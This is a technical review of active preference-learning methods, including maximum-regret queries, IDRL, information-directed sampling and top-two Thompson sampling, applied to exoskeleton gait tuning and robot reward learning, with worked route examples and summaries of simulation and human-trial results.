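The irreducible part is the variance that would remain if the program knew the value of every permitted action exactly. If a forbidden gait has a correlation of 0.9 with one permitted gait, and the other permitted gaits give no further information about it, 19% of the forbidden gait's variance remains however long the session lasts. In the second part, C is a constant and γ(n) is the most information about the target that n trials can provide. A smaller target usually has a smaller γ(n), so the program can learn about it faster.

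Trying forbidden actions can also provide information about permitted ones. When the reward function is smooth, as ROIAL assumes, feedback on a gait just outside the region of interest provides information about the gaits just inside it. In a simulation where the program could sample anywhere, Hübotter and colleagues found that both of their rules often tried actions outside the target and did better than a method that tried the most uncertain action inside it. Giving up this information makes sense for an exoskeleton, because collecting it would require the wearer to walk with a gait they can't tolerate.

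The same separation is useful for safe exploration. Hübotter and colleagues let the program try only actions that its model rates as safe with high confidence, while the target contains every action that could turn out to be both safe and the best. Because this target is much narrower than the set of all tolerable actions, the program expands the safe region mainly where a better action might lie, and doesn't use trials to prove that mediocre actions are safe. In two artificial problems and a simulated task of tuning a quadcopter's controller, the method matched or outperformed earlier safe methods.

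## Must the whole reward function be learned, or only what affects decisions?

Plain information gain treats all uncertainty about the reward function as worth reducing. But two reward functions can lead to the same action, and a program that only needs a good recommendation doesn't need to tell them apart. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) calls this "ambiguity tolerance". If every plausible reward function leads to the same outcome in an application, the remaining ambiguity does no harm there. ROIAL saves some effort by leaving out gaits below a reward threshold. Several other methods choose questions whose answers could change the decision.

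### Three routes

Suppose a delivery robot can take three routes to a customer. Each route has a score for speed and a score for smoothness, and the customer's reward is a weighted sum of the two:

reward = w · speed + (1 − w) · smoothness

The program has to learn w, which lies between 0 and 1.

| Route | Speed | Smoothness | Reward | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 9 | 0 | 9w | w is above 2/3 |
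| Middle | 6 | 6 | 6 | w is between 1/3 and 2/3 |
| Smooth | 0 | 9 | 9 − 9w | w is below 1/3 |

A closer estimate can give a worse recommendation, as with the two programs' estimates of the four gaits. Estimating a true weight of 0.4 as 0.6 causes no loss, but estimating a true weight of 0.30 as 0.35 puts the robot on the wrong route, with a loss of 0.3.

Now suppose the feedback so far leaves three equally likely weights: 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6. The smooth route is best under the first, and the middle route is best under the other two. With the logistic link and c = 1, the possible comparisons provide this much information, in bits:

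| Comparison | Information about w | Information about which route is best |
|---|---|---|
| Quick with middle | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Quick with smooth | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Middle with smooth | 0.37 | 0.32 |

Plain information gain favours comparing the quick route with the smooth one, partly because the answer helps to distinguish w = 0.4 from w = 0.6, even though the robot would choose the same route for either value. Comparing the middle route with the smooth one reveals less about w but more about which route to take.

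### Maximum-regret queries

Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, show the person only paths that are best under some plausible weights. For two sets of weights w₁ and w₂, with best paths a₁ and a₂, the score is

P(w₁) · P(w₂) · ( loss from a₁ if w₂ is true + loss from a₂ if w₁ is true )

The probabilities come from the posterior. For tasks with rewards, the loss is the fraction of the best possible reward that the robot would miss. For tasks with costs, it is the ratio of the path's cost to the lowest possible cost.

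In the example, taking the middle route when w is 0.1 loses 26% of the reward, and taking the smooth route when w is 0.6 loses 40%, so this pair of weights scores highest. The customer therefore compares the middle route with the smooth one. The quick route never appears, because none of the three weights makes it best. Self-Sparring draws its two actions at random, while maximum regret selects the pair where a mistake would lose the most reward.

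Wilde and Kulić's team compared the maximum regret rule with information gain on three simulated tasks, using ten questions per run. They measured the error in the weights and the "path error", how much worse the robot's chosen path is than the best one. In a driving task with four features, information gain gave more accurate weights, but the two rules ended with about the same path error. With extra driving features, information gain stopped improving after about six questions, while maximum regret brought the typical path error close to zero by the eighth.

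The third task had 19 weights, one for travel time and 18 for areas where the user did or didn't want the robot to go. The two rules learned the weights equally badly, but maximum regret found the best path in nearly every run after five questions, while information gain still had an average path error of about 0.15 after eight.

The questions were also easy to answer, since the two paths usually differed a lot in reward. In the simpler driving task, simulated users chose the better path 94% of the time under maximum regret and 84% under information gain. The maximum regret method needs a planner that can find the best path for any weights, which is slow for some robots. Wilde and colleagues did not test the method with people.

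### Information Directed Reward Learning

Maximum regret works only with comparisons of whole paths. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, propose a rule that can also use ratings, or questions about a single state. They call it IDRL. Write G(π) for the return of a policy π, the total reward it should collect. IDRL repeats three steps:

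1. Draw several reward functions from the posterior, as in Thompson sampling, and find the best policy for each. These policies are the candidates.
2. Choose the two candidates whose difference in return is most uncertain, which means maximising H( G(π₁) − G(π₂) ).
3. Ask the question whose answer y provides the most information about that difference, which means maximising I( G(π₁) − G(π₂); y ), where I stands for information gain.

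In one example, a robot can take four steps in a small grid to collect food for someone whose tastes it doesn't know. Only two plans could be the best. Both collect the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the choice between them depends on how much the person likes the apple and the corn. The robot therefore needs two ratings, while learning every reward would take four.

Queries could be chosen to identify the best policy directly, as in the last column of the route table. Lindner and colleagues avoid this because it requires a probability for every possible policy, and because it hardly matters which one is best if the leading candidates are almost equally good. But their substitute has a weakness in the route example. The difference between the middle and smooth routes is 9w − 3, so learning it exactly means learning w itself. If any pair were allowed, IDRL would choose quick with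 smooth, as plain information gain does. IDRL helps most when the reward function has many unknown parts and some of them, like the cherry, cancel out.

The clearest results come from a simulated corridor in which a robot must move forward and stop at a goal. A simulated expert rated 20 short clips of movement, and the researchers then measured the regret of the policy the program had learned. They tested a swimming robot and a four-legged one:

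| Method | Regret, swimmer | Regret, four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 11.8 | 15 |
| Plain information gain | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL, candidates updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, candidates updated once | 7.6 | 12 |

IDRL's queries were about the parts of the corridor that its current policies could reach, while the other methods' queries were spread over the whole corridor. IDRL did not necessarily learn a more accurate reward function overall. It also took about 40 hours of computing time per run, compared with two or three for the other methods.

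IDRL's advantage was smaller in other experiments. In the driving task, it was only slightly better than plain information gain. On eight standard robot-control tasks with 1,400 simulated comparisons each, it learned faster on average, but in a few of them it did worse than asking random questions.

Despite its name, IDRL differs from information-directed sampling, which considers the regret of each trial as well as the information gained. IDRL assumes that only the questions need to be limited and that the robot can try things out freely. It therefore aims for low simple regret, and would need changes before it could protect an exoskeleton wearer from bad gaits during learning.

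### Rewards that behave alike

Choosing the best path is only one use for a reward function. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer decide what counts as "the same behaviour". The designer supplies a function f(w, w′), which is high when two reward functions behave alike in the way that matters. The program then picks the question Q after which two random draws from the posterior should be most alike:

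score(Q) = Σ E[ P(y given w) · P(y given w′) · f(w, w′) ] / P̄(y), summed over the answers y

Here w and w′ are independent draws from the current posterior, E averages over them, and P̄(y) is the average probability of answer y. The program can estimate all of this from samples it already has, without recomputing the posterior for each possible answer.

For the three routes, let f be 0 if two weights recommend the same route and −1 if they don't. At the start, two sampled weights recommend different routes 44% of the time. Comparing quick with middle should lower this to 41%, quick with smooth to 33%, and middle with smooth to 26%, so the program asks about middle and smooth. If f is instead the logarithm of the posterior probability of w, the formula reduces to plain information gain.

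Ellis and colleagues tried three versions of f. The first checks whether two reward functions predict the same answers to a set of comparisons. The second is the EPIC distance, which ignores changes to a reward function that cannot affect the best policy. The third checks whether the two reward functions rank a set of paths similarly. For the first and third, the designer can take the comparisons or paths from the environment where the robot will work, even if the person answers questions about a different one.

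In one test, a simulated robot arm learned where a patient wanted a spoon. The questions showed one model of arm, but the reward was meant for another. In a second test, the program learned what makes a good comment from a Reddit forum about vets and applied it to a forum about philosophy. The comments were real, but the researchers simulated the preferences. The new rule beat plain information gain in both tests, and also on artificial data, by up to 85%. Matching f to the final measure of success usually helped, but on the Reddit data, the version based on predicted answers also did best on the ranking measure.

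### Recent versions

*Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (Giordani, Even and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a choice between two drugs for Parkinson's disease. The drugs affect 13 symptoms and side effects differently, so someone has to judge which overall outcome is better. A doctor compares pairs of outcomes, and the program estimates Ψ, the probability that a patient's outcome under one drug would be preferable to an outcome under the other. It selects the comparison with the highest information gain about Ψ, averaged over the patients who need a decision.

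The researchers simulated the doctor and varied how much the drugs' effects differed. The table gives the mean squared error in Ψ after 80 comparisons, multiplied by 1,000:

| Difference between the drugs | Random questions | Plain information gain | Information about Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 2.9 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Mild | 10.6 | 8.7 | 2.4 |
| Strong | 24.3 | 18.3 | 1.3 |

When the drugs lead to nearly identical outcomes, targeting the decision brings no benefit. When the outcomes differed mildly, targeting the decision cut the regret of the resulting treatment choices to about a quarter of the regret under plain information gain.

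*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) studies a program that chooses situations and asks an expert to demonstrate what to do in them. One of the paper's rules for choosing situations is designed to gain information about the reward. Another is designed to find where the program's current policy is making a mistake, and gives more weight to situations that the policy often reaches. In a 10 × 10 grid with only two starting points, the second rule reached zero regret within 50 demonstrations and the first did worse. In an 8 × 8 grid where the program could start anywhere, the two rules did about equally well on both aims. This makes sense, because a program that may start anywhere needs to know about most of the grid.

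Researchers are also applying these methods to larger problems. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that both a reward-information rule and a rule based on the risk of regret clearly beat choosing questions at random in a simulated Moon landing.

### When the rest of the reward function matters

Suppose roadworks close the middle route. The robot must now choose between the quick and smooth routes, and the better choice depends on whether w is above one half. If w is 0.4, the smooth route earns 5.4 and the quick one 3.6; if w is 0.6, these figures are reversed. A program that stopped learning after narrowing w to between 1/3 and 2/3 would not have enough information to choose. Lindner and colleagues themselves warn that IDRL learns a good policy for one environment and may not be the best way to learn a reward function that works in others.

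Trying to learn the full reward function doesn't guarantee transfer either if all the evidence comes from one environment. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves this for a wide class of models of how people give demonstrations. No matter how many demonstrations the program sees, it may learn a reward function that recommends the wrong behaviour once the same actions have different effects. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that demonstrations from two experts are enough for transfer if the experts have the same reward and work in sufficiently different environments. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Villin, Freihaut and colleagues have the program choose the environments, which greatly reduces the number of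 demonstrations it needs.

For learning from comparisons, Wilde and colleagues tested how well errors in one driving scene predict errors in five others. They took 40 sets of true weights and made 200 estimates of each. Path error in the first scene correlated at 0.92 with path error in the new scenes, while weight error correlated at only 0.28. Nearly perfect weights gave the best path in every scene, but with larger weight errors the results varied widely. So a partly learned reward function is a poor basis for transfer, even if its weights look fairly close. In the task with 18 areas, neither error was predictive, because a path through one part of the map reveals little about the user's wishes for the rest.

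A program can deal with this by asking about more varied situations. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) lets the program invent the environment as well as the two paths, for example by replacing grass with gravel on a map. Like maximum regret, CRED compares paths that are best under different plausible weights, but it picks the environment and pair that give the most information about the weights. In the route example, it could ask the customer to imagine that the middle route is closed.

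Twenty-five people tested CRED by answering six questions for each method and task. The researchers told them what to value so that the learned rewards could be compared with correct ones. When the task was to carry a cup across a cluttered table, CRED's rewards had a median correlation of 0.97 with the correct ones, against 0.51 for a method that kept the environment fixed. For delivery routes, the figures were 0.78 and 0.38. A method that used random paths in random environments scored 0.75 on the table task and 0.57 on delivery routes, and its difference from CRED on the table task was not statistically significant. Varying the environment therefore seems to account for part of the benefit. The study measured the rewards' accuracy over a wide range of situations, which is encouraging for transfer, but it did not measure how well the robot then performed in new places.

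Apart from transfer, researchers may want the full reward function because it is itself the result they are after. Bajgar and colleagues mention research on what motivates mice in a maze and what drivers prefer. In the route example, a customer who cares more about speed and one who cares more about smoothness can both get the middle route, so the recommendation alone does not explain why either would choose it.

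A full reward function is also easier for other people to check, because they can test its predictions by asking the customer. A weight of 0.4 predicts that the customer will choose smooth over quick 86% of the time, and a weight of 0.6 predicts 14%. The recommendation "take the middle route" doesn't predict how the customer would choose between those two.

Programs that target decisions still produce a reward function, but it may be unreliable wherever the decision didn't depend on it. Giordani and colleagues warn that their program may learn less accurate preferences for patient groups that are rare in its target population. Anyone reusing such a reward function should therefore look at the posterior's uncertainty as well as its best estimate.

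## Can one rule weigh regret against information?

Thompson sampling doesn't account for how much the program would learn from an answer. Maximising information gain does, but it disregards how unpleasant the next gait is likely to be. Information-directed sampling considers both by dividing regret by information. Other rules add the two, penalise each question, or change how often Thompson sampling tests the gait that currently looks best.

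### The price of a bit

In *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* (2017), Russo and Van Roy start from two numbers for each action. One is its expected regret Δ(a), the amount by which it should fall short of the best action. The other is g(a), the information its outcome should give about which action is best. The program then chooses a probability p(a) for each action so as to minimise the information ratio

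( Σ p(a) · Δ(a) )² / Σ p(a) · g(a)

and draws the next action with those probabilities. The ratio is a price, in squared regret, for each bit of information. Squaring makes one large loss count for more than several small ones.

The table shows the trade-off between regret and information for each of the four gaits when the wearer has just tried A. For simplicity, it uses information about all the rewards, taken from the earlier table, instead of information about which gait is best. The expected reward of the best gait is about 1.3, which is higher than A's 1.0 because another gait may turn out to be better than A.

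| Next gait | Expected regret | Information (bits) | Squared regret per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A again | 0.3 | 0 | infinite |
| B | 0.4 | 0.06 | 3 |
| C | 1.5 | 0.12 | 19 |
| D | 3.3 | 0.20 | 54 |

The program picks B. D would provide about three times as much information, but with eight times the regret. The three gaits provide roughly 0.04, 0.05 and 0.08 bits about which gait is best. Using those figures raises every gait's regret relative to the information it provides, but B's is still the lowest by far.

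Mixing two actions can give a lower ratio of squared expected regret to information gain than always taking the more informative one. If B and C were unavailable for this trial, the best choice would be D with probability 1/10 and A otherwise, which lowers the ratio from 54 to 18. In general, if the favourite has expected regret s and gives no information, and the alternative has expected regret s′, the best probability for the alternative is s/(s′ − s), or 1 if that is smaller. As the program becomes more confident in its favourite, s shrinks and it explores less. Russo and Van Roy prove that the program never needs to mix more than two actions.

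They also show why the rule needs randomness. If a deterministic rule based only on the posterior ever picks an action that gives no information, such as A again, the posterior stays the same and the rule picks that action forever. If it never picks such an action, it can never settle on the best action when that action's reward is already known exactly.

### From the ratio to a regret bound

Write Ψₜ for the information ratio in trial t, Δₜ for the expected regret and gₜ for the expected information. By definition,

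Δₜ = √Ψₜ · √gₜ

Suppose the ratio never exceeds some number λ. Total regret is then at most √λ times the sum of the √gₜ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of T square roots is at most √T times the square root of their total, Σ gₜ. That total cannot exceed H, the program's initial entropy about which action is best, because each bit it gains removes a bit of that uncertainty. Therefore

expected cumulative regret ≤ √( λ · H · T )

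This argument holds however the program chooses its actions, so the bound covers Thompson sampling too. Russo and Van Roy had already proved limits on the ratio for Thompson sampling. If all rewards lie within a range of width 1, and we measure information with natural logarithms, the ratio is at most K/2 for K unrelated actions and at most d/2 when the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. Information-directed sampling uses whichever action probabilities give the lowest ratio, and the options include the probabilities Thompson sampling would use. For the same posterior, its ratio is therefore never higher than Thompson sampling's, so both limits apply to it as well.

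The bound is weak for short sessions. With 15 step lengths, each equally likely to be the best, H is 2.7 and λ is 7.5. For 20 trials the bound is just over 20, but total regret over 20 trials cannot exceed 20. For 2,000 trials the bound is about 200, or 0.1 per trial.

The limits K/2 and d/2 also assume that the program sees the reward of the action it tries. With comparisons, the ratio has no such limit, because comparing two equally bad gaits produces a lot of regret and very little information. A guarantee for comparisons therefore requires bounding the ratio separately, as Novoseller and colleagues did for Dueling Posterior Sampling.

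### Actions that are useful but never the best

Thompson sampling tries an action only if it might be the best one. Russo and Van Roy construct a problem where this is a serious mistake. Suppose there are actions numbered 1 to 100, and only one of them, action θ, gives a reward of 1, while the rest give nothing. Another action, numbered 0, gives a reward of 1/(2θ). This is never more than one half, so Thompson sampling never tries action 0, even though trying it once would identify the best action.

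Thompson sampling never tries action 0. It tries the ordinary actions one after another, losing about 50 on average before it finds the winner. Information-directed sampling compares actions by their squared regret per bit of information. This ratio is about 12 for an ordinary action, because trying it will probably rule out only that action, and about 0.14 for action 0. The program therefore tries action 0 once, loses less than 1, and has no regret after that.

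A second example is closer to preference learning. A shop shows a customer several products at a time, and each product suits one type of customer. If the shop knew the customer's type, it would fill the display with products for that type, so Thompson sampling always shows products for a single type. Information-directed sampling shows a mixture and uses the customer's pick to narrow down the type. With 30 types, five products per display and a customer who chooses reliably, it needs at most six displays to identify the type, while Thompson sampling may need about 30.

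On ordinary problems the advantage is smaller. With ten unrelated actions that either succeed or fail, average regret over 1,000 trials was 18 for information-directed sampling and 28 for Thompson sampling. With normally distributed rewards, Russo and Van Roy used a version that takes less computation because it replaces information with a variance. Its average regret was 58, against 69 for Thompson sampling, but its bad runs were worse. One run in twenty had regret above 158, compared with 127 for Thompson sampling. The first version needed about a hundredth of a second per decision for ten actions, hundreds of times longer than Thompson sampling. That delay could matter to a busy website, though hardly to someone walking in an exoskeleton.

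### Counting the trials that remain

Like Thompson sampling, information-directed sampling ignores how many trials are left. The knowledge gradient, an older rule that Russo and Van Roy include in their tests, does not. It picks the action with the highest value of

μ(a) + (trials left after this one) · (expected rise in the highest posterior mean)

The second part counts information only if it could improve the program's next recommendation. The expected rise for gait B is about 0.04, so the program tries B if at least three trials will remain afterwards. Otherwise it stays with A, which is sensible near the end of a fitting.

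The expected rise is zero for C and D, because the program would still recommend A after a single win by either. So the knowledge gradient would not try D here even with a thousand trials left, although several wins in a row could show that D is the best gait. Russo and Van Roy criticise the rule for giving no value to information that becomes useful only when combined with later answers.

In their simulations with normally distributed rewards, the knowledge gradient did slightly better in short sessions, with an average regret of 15.3 against 16.1 over 25 trials. It did worse over 2,000 trials, with an average regret of 80 against 68. It is a reasonable competitor for a session as short as an exoskeleton fitting.

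### Adding regret and information

Qi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling*, extend the idea to the setting of Dueling Posterior Sampling, in which a program makes sequences of moves and learns from a person's comparisons of whole paths. In each round it generates one path from a fixed baseline policy and another from the policy with the highest value of

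expected total reward + (λ/2) · information about a learning target

The person says which path they prefer, and the program updates its posterior.

A sum like this needs a careful choice of what the information should be about. Russo and Van Roy describe a shop that can display as many products as it likes to a customer who always picks their favourite, so displaying everything is always best. But a program that adds a large enough bonus for information about all the customer's preferences will keep leaving out the favourite, because the customer would pick it and the program would learn nothing new.

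Qi and colleagues partly address this problem by learning about a simplified copy of the environment, which they call a surrogate. They divide the possible environments into K groups, so that the best policy for one environment earns nearly the same total reward (within ε) in every other environment in its group. The surrogate is the average of the environments in the true environment's group. The program therefore needs at most log K of information, however complicated the real environment is. It doesn't need to learn the differences within a group, but it may still give up reward to tell two groups apart when both lead to the same policy.

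The guarantee, for T rounds with H moves per path, is

expected regret ≤ α · √( T · H · log K ) + T · ε + T₀

where α is at most H + 1 and T₀ is a constant that does not depend on T. The proof still uses the information ratio, because a regret Δ minus a bonus (λ/2)·g is never more than Δ²/(2λg). It sets λ in proportion to √T, so a program that expects four times as many rounds gives information twice the weight.

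With S states and A possible moves, the bound grows as H²√(SAT), apart from logarithmic factors. For a tiny problem with ten states, four moves and five-step paths, the paper's formula falls below the largest possible regret only after about 75,000 rounds, even if T₀ is zero.

Three features of the result make it less useful for someone who has to experience the paths:

- The regret counts only the path from the chosen policy. A wearer who also had to walk the baseline path every time would get no credit for that discomfort.
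- The information term includes the numerical rewards along the path, which the program never observes. A faster version of the algorithm leaves the person's answer out of the term altogether. The bonus therefore sends the program towards unfamiliar moves, but doesn't favour pairs that the person could compare easily.
- The proof assumes that the posterior eventually concentrates on the true environment. When both paths have the same length, comparisons cannot fix the zero point of the rewards, so the assumption can hold only if the prior fixes it.

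Qi and colleagues present the work as theory, and the main text contains no experiments. Their bound shows that a weighted sum can have low regret in the long run, but not whether it would beat Thompson sampling with a real person.

### Charging for questions

The rules so far ask for an answer in every round. Sometimes trying an action is cheap and the person's attention is expensive, as when a program can produce thousands of paths but someone has to read or watch each pair. Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, therefore count questions separately from regret. Their Thompson sampling version works as follows:

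1. Draw a reward function and a model of the moves' effects from the posterior, and find the best policy for them.
2. Generate one path from this policy and one from the previous round's policy.
3. Draw many pairs of reward functions, r and r′, from the posterior. For each pair, calculate how far r and r′ disagree about the difference in reward between the two paths, and average the results.
4. Ask the person to compare the paths only if this average is above a threshold ε.

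Using the previous policy is similar to how CoSpar compares each gait with the last one. Another reason to use it, according to Wu and Sun, is that two paths drawn from the same policy look more and more alike as the policy becomes more predictable, so comparing them provides little information.

For the four gaits, the average disagreement about the comparison with A is 0 for A itself, 0.7 for B, 1.2 for C and 2.3 for D. With a threshold of 1, the program would ask about C or D but not about B, although the person would still experience B.

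A second version, for rewards that are a weighted sum of d known features, adds random noise to its estimates instead of drawing from a posterior. Leaving out logarithmic factors and terms that don't depend on ε, its regret grows with ε · T · √d, and the number of questions is at most proportional to d⁴/ε². If ε is T^(−β), with β between 0 and one half, then for large T

regret ≈ T^(1−β) and questions ≈ T^(2β)

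For 10,000 rounds, and ignoring all constants, this gives:

| β | Regret | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1/2 | 100 | 10,000 |

Halving the regret requires four times as many questions. Wu and Sun cite an earlier proof that no algorithm can improve on these powers of T across all problems. Their Thompson sampling version achieves the same powers, averaged over the prior.

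The constants they leave out can be very large. One of them reflects how little an answer reveals when one path is much better than the other. When total rewards can differ by up to 10, this constant is about 22,000, as in the bound by Ben Yahmed and colleagues, and the limit on the number of questions grows with its square. Wu and Sun give no experiments in the main text, so the table shows how the bounds scale but can't be used to estimate how many questions will be needed.

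Average disagreement also differs from information gain. Suppose the program assigns equal probability to one path being better by 5 and by 10. The average disagreement is 2.5, so with a threshold of 1 the program would ask the person to compare the paths. Yet the person would choose the better path more than 99% of the time in either case, so the program would learn almost nothing from the answer. A threshold on information gain would avoid this question.

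Skipping questions saves an exoskeleton wearer very little time, because they have already done the walking and saying which gait felt better takes a few seconds. The method makes more sense when people judge recordings or written answers.

### Testing the favourite less often

Top-two Thompson sampling, described earlier as a remedy for repeated draws, also balances regret against information, but without calculating any information. It tests its first candidate, the leader, with probability β, and otherwise tests an alternative, the challenger. When β = 1, it is ordinary Thompson sampling.

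The change matters most when confidence in one action is already high. If that action has a 95% chance of being the best, ordinary Thompson sampling tests the alternatives only about once in 20 trials, so it takes a long time to reach 99%. *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best Arm Identification* measured the delay on five actions with success rates from 10% to 50%. Ordinary Thompson sampling needed over 60% more trials than the top-two version at β = 1/2 to reach 95% confidence in the best action, and over 250% more to reach 99%.

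In *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments*, Qin and Russo (2024) treat β as a way to trade regret against the length of the experiment. In their model, a program tests several treatments on part of a large population, then stops and gives everyone else the treatment it estimates to be best. Regret covers the whole population, including people treated after the experiment ends. This setup resembles a short fitting followed by years of use, if we count each day of use as one more person.

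They prove that for any β of at least 1/3, some method satisfies both of these limits as the population grows:

length of experiment ≤ shortest possible / (1 − β)

total regret ≤ lowest possible / β

At β = 1/2, top-two Thompson sampling keeps both regret and experiment length to at most twice their minimums. At β = 0.9, regret is at most 11% above its minimum, and the experiment is at most ten times as long as the shortest possible one. As regret approaches its minimum, the experiment's length relative to the shortest possible one grows without limit. Accepting regret a few per cent above its minimum therefore makes the experiment much shorter.

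β decides only how often to test the favourite. The remaining trials go to challengers in proportion to their chance of being the best. If the program already has strong evidence against one action, that action rarely becomes the challenger, and the trials go to closer rivals. Qin and Russo show that in the long run the evidence against every losing action grows at the same rate, and that this is the most efficient way to divide the trials whatever the experiment costs.

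They also give a formula that sets β during the experiment, so that nobody has to tune it. If the leader has had a share p₁ of the trials so far and costs C₁ per trial, and the challenger has p₂ and C₂, the program tests the leader with probability

p₂C₂ / ( p₁C₁ + p₂C₂ )

Here the penalty for a trial is the action's estimated shortfall plus a fixed part for prolonging the experiment. Suppose the fixed part is 0.1. The leader has no estimated shortfall and has had 60% of the trials, while the challenger has an estimated shortfall of 0.5 and has had 20%. The program then tests the leader with probability 2/3. If the fixed part rises to 1, that probability falls to 1/3, because finishing quickly now matters more than avoiding a poor trial.

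These results describe very large populations. Qin and Russo warn against relying on them when the population is small, testing is expensive or the actions are almost equally good, since it may then be better to settle quickly for an imperfect choice. In *Top Two Algorithms Revisited* (2022), Jourdan, Degenne and colleagues extend the theory from normally distributed outcomes to any outcomes within fixed limits, and find that the leader can simply be the action with the best average so far. All these results concern numerical outcomes of single actions, and none of the papers proves anything for comparisons. However, a comparison needs two actions, and the leader and challenger are an obvious pair to show.

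## What have simulations and trials with people shown?

No published trial seems to have tested Thompson sampling and information gain on the same people. Most of the evidence comes from small studies that aim either to minimise regret or to gain information. The closest to a direct comparison is a 2026 robot study in which every participant used an information-gain program, a program that searches for high rewards without Thompson sampling, and a hybrid of the two.

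### The POLAR simulations

In the POLAR comparison described earlier, which used one artificial reward function, Thompson sampling concentrated its trials on high rewards, while region-restricted information gain spread them more widely. Tucker and colleagues show this only in a picture, next to one for random sampling, and give no numbers for regret or accuracy. The picture confirms that both rules behave as intended on this function, but it doesn't show how much reward is lost by using information gain, or how much accuracy is gained.

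Simulations tested the effect of different kinds of feedback, with 50 runs for each combination. Under both rules, the program learned better with each kind of feedback added to the comparisons. However, these results don't show which rule is better, because the two were tested differently. Thompson sampling searched a function with six settings and was scored by the simple regret of its recommendation. Information gain explored a function with three settings and was scored by the average error in its predicted labels. A fair test would run both rules on the same function and report both scores for each.

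The simulated users also gave unusually good suggestions. After a poor action, the simulation looked up and suggested the best action within a set distance, although simulated noise could reverse the preference. A real wearer has to guess how an untried gait will feel.

In simulations on a function with three settings, averaged over 100 runs, LineCoSpar found high rewards faster than CoSpar. The test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from LineCoSpar's search along lines, because Tucker and colleagues also replaced CoSpar's normal link with a logistic one.

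### Searching for a comfortable setting

In CoSpar's step-length trial, the three able-bodied volunteers finished their 20 walks and then tried three more gaits. Tucker and colleagues chose the step lengths with the highest, middle and lowest estimated reward, and each volunteer ranked them without knowing which was which. All three rankings matched the program's. A random ranking would match one time in six, so all three would match by chance one time in 216. The program had clearly learned something about each person, although telling the best of 15 step lengths from the worst is an easy test. One volunteer also completed two searches over pairs of settings, step length with step duration and step length with step width, and the blind rankings again matched the program's.

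In LineCoSpar's trial, six able-bodied people who had never used an exoskeleton tried gaits that varied in six settings: step length, duration, width and height, and how far the pelvis tilts sideways and forwards. Each person completed 30 trials in about an hour. The researchers then had each wearer compare the recommended gait with four random ones, without telling them that this validation stage had begun. Four wearers preferred the recommended gait every time, one preferred it three times, and one preferred it once.

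In total, people preferred the recommended gait in 20 of 24 comparisons, which is good evidence for the group as a whole but much weaker evidence about any one person. Someone with no real preference would still have a 31% chance of picking the recommended gait in at least three out of four comparisons.

Tucker and colleagues also found a statistically significant correlation between how often LineCoSpar tried a region of gaits and how highly it rated that region. This shows that Thompson sampling worked as designed, but it isn't evidence that the wearers liked those gaits, because the ratings are LineCoSpar's own estimates.

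Lee and colleagues (2023) pursued the same aim without Thompson sampling. In *User preference optimization for control of ankle exoskeletons*, they tuned four settings of an ankle exoskeleton: the strength of the assistance, its timing, and how quickly it builds up and dies away. An evolutionary algorithm generated variations on promising settings, and a neural network predicted which of them the wearer would like. The wearer then compared the new setting with their previous choice. The network had already been trained on data from people in an earlier study, whereas CoSpar starts from scratch with each wearer. According to the University of Michigan's *Choosing exoskeleton settings like a Pandora radio station*, most participants were repeatedly choosing the same setting by their 45th decision.

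Liu and colleagues used a version of UCB, which scores each setting by its estimated reward plus an allowance for uncertainty. Their program shows the wearer two settings, one chosen with a larger allowance than the other. Both allowances shrink during the session. Among the four gaits, an allowance of 1.6 standard deviations would select B, and one below 0.25 would select A. They tested the program on five able-bodied people who already knew the hip exoskeleton.

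All three research groups checked their results by having wearers compare the learned setting with random ones:

| Trial | People | Settings tuned | Length of search | Learned setting preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineCoSpar | 6 | 6 | 30 trials | 83% |
| Lee and colleagues | 13 or 14 | 4 | up to 50 comparisons | 88% |
| Liu and colleagues | 5 | 6 | 20 comparisons | 91% |

(The dataset from the ankle study lists 13 people, and the university's account mentions 14.)

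The percentages don't show which program is best, because the devices, settings and random alternatives all differed. They also don't show that any program found a wearer's favourite gait. If a wearer answers with perfect consistency and prefers the learned gait to 90% of random gaits, the learned gait is in roughly their top tenth. With six settings of ten values each, that tenth contains 100,000 gaits. But if the wearer sometimes makes mistakes, even their true favourite might win only 90% of the time, and the test can't distinguish these two cases.

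The result also depends on how much the random alternatives differ from the optimised setting. Liu and colleagues found that wearers chose the optimised setting less often when the random one resembled it. The usual answer model predicts this, but it means a researcher could raise the score just by allowing more extreme alternatives.

Comparing the learned setting with a sensible alternative is a harder test than comparing it with random settings. *Shortcomings of human-in-the-loop optimization of an ankle-foot prosthesis emulator* describes one participant's search for a comfortable prosthesis controller. In each round, the participant tried five controllers several times, for 23 seconds at a time, and said whether each was better or worse than the one before. At the end, they compared the optimised controller with a generic one and with the one that had started the search, and liked the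 starting controller best. One case can't show how often this happens, but a comparison with random controllers might well not have revealed the problem.

Another sensible alternative is to let people adjust the device themselves, without a program choosing what to try next. In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave 11 healthy people a remote control to adjust four timings of a hip exoskeleton. The participants took 11 minutes on average to find a setting they were happy with, and typically tried about 30 settings. Walking with the chosen setting took 17% less energy than walking with the exoskeleton providing no assistance.

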